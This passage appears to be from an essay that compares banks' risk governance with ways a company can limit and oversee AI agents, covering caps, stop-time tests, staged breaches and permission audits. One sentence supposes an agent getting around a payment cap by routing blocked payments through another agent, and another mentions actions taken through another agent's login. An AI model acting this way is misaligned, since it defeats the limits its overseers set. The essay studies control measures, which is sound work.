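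More recently, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) also found no reduction in risk at banks that the law forced to adopt a committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily did have lower risk, especially when its members knew more about risk. When experts made up half the committee, the bad-loan ratio was about 0.25 percentage points lower, compared with an average ratio of only 0.5% in 2006. Voluntary adopters' share prices fell less on their worst days but were more volatile overall, and large banks that already had committees came through the 2008 crisis no better than those without.

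Banks that choose to set up a committee are probably the ones that expect to benefit from it, so their results don't show what a reluctant bank would gain. Stulz and colleagues also interviewed committee chairs, who said they actively monitored the bank instead of simply approving management's proposals, though they were describing their own work. The chairs also said that regulatory matters took up about half of their meetings, which left less time for monitoring.

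### Appetite statements in use

These studies are about officers and committees, but a bank can have excellent officers and committees and still have a poor risk appetite statement. In *Risk governance*, Gontarek and Belghitar looked more directly at what boards do about risk appetite, using American bank holding companies that adopted stricter standards after regulators intervened. Companies that adopted risk appetite practices had significantly better headline performance, and the practices were also strongly associated with tail risk. But well-run banks may have been quicker to adopt the practices, so the study is only moderate evidence that the practices themselves helped.

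Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, reviewed seven large financial firms for its *Director and officer oversight of non‑financial risk report* (2019), interviewing 60 directors and executives and obtaining more than 29,000 documents. All seven firms had a board-approved risk appetite statement, but management often operated outside it for months or years with the board's tacit acceptance.

Most of the breaches were of limits on non-financial risk, which covers failed processes and systems, broken rules and misconduct. At one firm, all three financial risks stayed within appetite for two years, while two of the three non-financial risks were outside it throughout and the third was close to it. At another, 94% of financial risk measures were within appetite in September 2018, compared with 38% of non-financial ones.

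This was partly because some boards had set limits nobody could meet. In their statements, two firms had in effect promised to comply with every law, so any breach put them outside their appetite. The measures were also poor. One firm had no appetite for "deliberate, material or notable systemic breaches" but measured only whether breaches were material. At another, the chief risk officer doubted one measure and expected to abandon it, while the chair of the risk committee defended it and didn't know of any plan to drop it.

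ASIC picked seven firms in an industry that had just been through a public inquiry into misconduct, so they may not be typical. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of risk within the same firm is hard to explain by a generally careless board. The contrast is also a bad sign for limits on agents, because most of the harm agents could do, from wrong payments to exposed records, is what banks call non-financial risk, while the limits with the better record cover financial risks such as loans and bond holdings.

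The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has found slow progress. In its yearly review of 105 banks, *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), scores for governance and risk management improved but were still below average. Weaknesses persisted in how well boards work and in how banks add up and report their risks. The ECB also expects risk appetite frameworks to cover loans to heavily indebted companies. Six banks had made too little progress in managing these loans, so it raised their capital requirements by an average of 0.16% of risk-weighted assets, or €160 million for a bank with €100 billion of such assets.

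Supervisors are also becoming less prescriptive about governance. In June 2026 the ECB said it would replace its draft guide on governance and risk culture with a report on good practices, due in early 2027. The draft had attracted more than 1,000 comments, according to FStech's *ECB to streamline governance requirements to ditch outdated advice*. A bank will be able to comply with the law without adopting any of the good practices if it has suitable alternatives. This seems reasonable, given how little benefit the American studies found from compulsory committees.

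### Capital and loss histories

A bad loan and a bad trade both reduce a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses, so the bank can add the losses together. A company can't add a wrong payment to an exposed customer record in the same way, which is why the invented company's board set a separate tolerance for each. But separate tolerances don't help management decide whether to spend the next $100,000 on protecting records or preventing outages, so the board has to make that judgement.

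ASIC found that banks ignored their limits on non-financial risks, many of which have no common unit. This makes the lack of a common unit for AI agents' risks look more serious, though I doubt it was the main reason banks ignored those limits.

 Unattainable targets, poor measures and a lack of consequences explain the breaches better, and a company can avoid all of them.

An equivalent for a bank's capital is harder to find. A bank holds capital to pay for the losses its board accepts, whereas the invented company's board accepted $2 million of losses without setting anything aside. The company could keep a reserve or buy insurance, but neither would make exposed records private again.

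Banks also have decades of data on defaults, while an agent's model may change every few months. This matters less for ordinary errors, because the payments agent makes more than 60,000 payments a quarter, so the company can gather data on them quickly. The frequency of rare disasters is harder to estimate. If the agent goes a quarter without one, the company can be 95% confident only that they happen fewer than three times a quarter on average, or 12 times a year. If the supplier then changes the model, even that conclusion may no longer hold.

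Long histories can mislead banks too. Ellul and Yerramilli discuss one explanation of the 2008 crisis, that managers judged risks by the past and neglected events that seemed unlikely. Agents are easier to test than loan officers, because a company can run a new version on 10,000 old cases overnight and add rare dangers, while a bank can't rerun 2008 with different staff. But testers can include only the dangers they think of, so the company still needs caps based on the worst case.

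### Agents can't be dismissed

A limit on a trader works partly because the trader could lose a bonus or a job for breaching it. Those penalties don't apply to an AI agent, which may also finish its task in a way nobody foresaw, for instance by passing blocked payments to another agent with its own cap.

However, the threat of dismissal did not restrain JPMorgan's traders very well, and hard limits don't depend on it. The managers who decide what agents may do can still lose their bonuses. An employer also has more control over an agent than over a trader. It can record everything the agent does, remove a permission in seconds, and test the agent again afterwards. The company should apply a limit to the result, such as all the money leaving its bank account, instead of to one agent's payments, because that makes the limit harder for an agent to get around.

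Human supervision transfers less well. Ellul and Yerramilli raise the possibility that traders can change a bank's risks too quickly for even a sophisticated risk team to follow. Agents are faster than traders, and a company may run thousands of them.

### Examiners and unaffordable harms

Bank supervisors have legal powers over banks that few outsiders have over a company using agents. The ECB could raise six banks' capital requirements, and ASIC could demand documents. AI laboratories have begun to face reporting and audit duties, but these are new and much narrower than banking supervision.

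Legal powers don't guarantee that limits work. The Dodd-Frank Act produced committees without a measurable fall in risk, and the seven Australian firms were already under supervision when they spent years outside their risk appetites. The powers may matter most for finding problems. A board that has quietly accepted a breach has little reason to publicise it, and at the Australian firms, the length of some breaches emerged only when an outsider had access to internal records. An auditor could do the same for the invented company, but the company could restrict the auditor's access or ignore the findings. A large customer or an insurer could help by making a satisfactory audit a condition of its contract.

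The comparison with finance is weakest for harms that no one can absorb. The invented company can survive a $500,000 loss, but a laboratory can't compensate people whom its agents have killed. Other industries do set tolerances for deaths, even though money can't make up for them. Aviation regulators, for example, limit the probability of catastrophic failures. But engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail much better than anyone can estimate how often an agent will attempt something catastrophic. An organisation that can neither estimate the chance of such a harm nor block the actions that lead to it should not give the job to an agent.

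The main financial mechanisms transfer to agents unevenly:

| Mechanism | How well it transfers | Why, or what has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Board's risk appetite statement | With changes | Needs separate tolerances for harms without a price |
| Hard limits on the size and rate of actions | As it is | Trading programs already work under such limits |
| Loss estimates based on past data | Poorly for rare failures | The agent changes before enough data exist |
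| Warning thresholds and escalation | With changes | Someone or something must contain the agent before managers meet |
| Exceptions with an expiry date | As it is | Software can restore the old limit automatically |
| Independent risk function | With changes | Its staff must be able to test agents |
| Named owners and deferred pay | With changes | They influence the people responsible, not the agent |
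| Capital to absorb losses | Poorly beyond financial losses | Money can't undo deaths or exposed records |
| Examination by supervisors | Poorly for most organisations | Few outsiders can compel them to change |

### Staged breaches and measured stop times

An organisation can learn more about whether its limits work by causing problems on purpose than by checking that it has a statement, a committee and a risk officer. That check isn't enough, since banks with all three have still ignored their limits.

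The invented company could stage 20 breaches over a year without warning the staff on duty. An engineer might give an agent a harmless permission that isn't listed in its inventory entry, or a clerk might deliberately skip the midday check. Staff pass only if they contain the agent and the named person makes a decision by the deadline. Noticing the breach is not enough, because many people at Credit Suisse noticed Archegos's breaches and the bank still failed to contain them.

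Even if staff pass all 20 tests, the company can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that they would mishandle fewer than about one in seven breaches of the same kinds. They might do worse with a kind of breach that nobody thought to stage. A single failure can be more useful than a perfect score because it reveals a fault to fix, such as a report sitting unread for a week.

To measure the stop time, the company could send a wrong payment to an account it controls and time how long staff take to halt the agent. Timing should start with the payment, not the first alert. The tests should also come at inconvenient times, such as lunch or the last day of the month.

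Basing the cap on the average test result can allow much larger losses than intended. Suppose 11 tests take 40 minutes each and the twelfth takes 190 minutes because the only clerk who can halt the agent is away. The average is 52.5 minutes, which gives an hourly cap of about $571,000 to keep losses within $500,000. With that cap, a fault that takes 190 minutes to stop could cost $1.8 million. Using the longest time instead gives a cap of about $158,000. Even 190 minutes is not a true worst case, because there is a one in 13 chance that the next test will take longer than all 12, if conditions stay the same. The company could also train a second clerk, which would be much cheaper than operating under the lower cap.

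### Granted and used permissions

Every quarter, the company could compare what each agent's login allows with what the agent has done. If a coding agent has 60 permissions and has used 18 of them, someone should justify the other 42 or remove them. Some of the removed permissions will turn out to be necessary for rare jobs, such as restoring a backup, so engineers need a quick way to give them back.

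A large number of unused permissions shows that the agent has more access than its recent work required, but an agent with few unused permissions isn't necessarily safe. The payments agent sends money all day, and its permission to do so could allow more damage than dozens of unused ones. Comparing the permissions granted with those used also can't show whether the agent used them properly, and it will miss actions the agent took through another agent's login.

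### Incident rates before and after limits

Counting incidents before and after introducing a limit can mislead a company about whether the limit works. Suppose the payments agent makes 30 wrong payments in the quarter before a new limit and 15 in the quarter after. A fall this large would be unlikely by chance if errors are independent, but the supplier may have improved the model in the meantime, or the second quarter may have had fewer difficult invoices. The count could also rise after a useful limit, because staff have started looking for errors they used to miss. The company should at least compare errors per 1,000 payments, and have someone check the same number of randomly chosen payments in each quarter.

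The company can do better with its 40 coding agents by copying the method that Balasubramanyan and colleagues used for banks. It could choose 20 agents at random, apply the new limits to them first, and compare the two groups. Suppose faulty changes fall from 24 a month to 12 among the agents with limits, and from 22 to 18 among the others. The first group's number would probably have fallen by about four anyway, so the limits seem to have prevented about eight faulty changes a month.

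With counts this small, chance alone could easily produce a difference of eight. The company would need about five months of similar results, both before and after the change, to be reasonably confident that the limits helped. It should also check whether programmers have moved their riskiest work to the agents without limits, because that would make the limits look more effective than they are.

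Even a clear result would provide little evidence about disasters, because neither group is likely to have one during the trial. To judge how well it is protected against disasters, the company would have to look at the staged breaches, the longest stop times, and how much damage its caps still allow.
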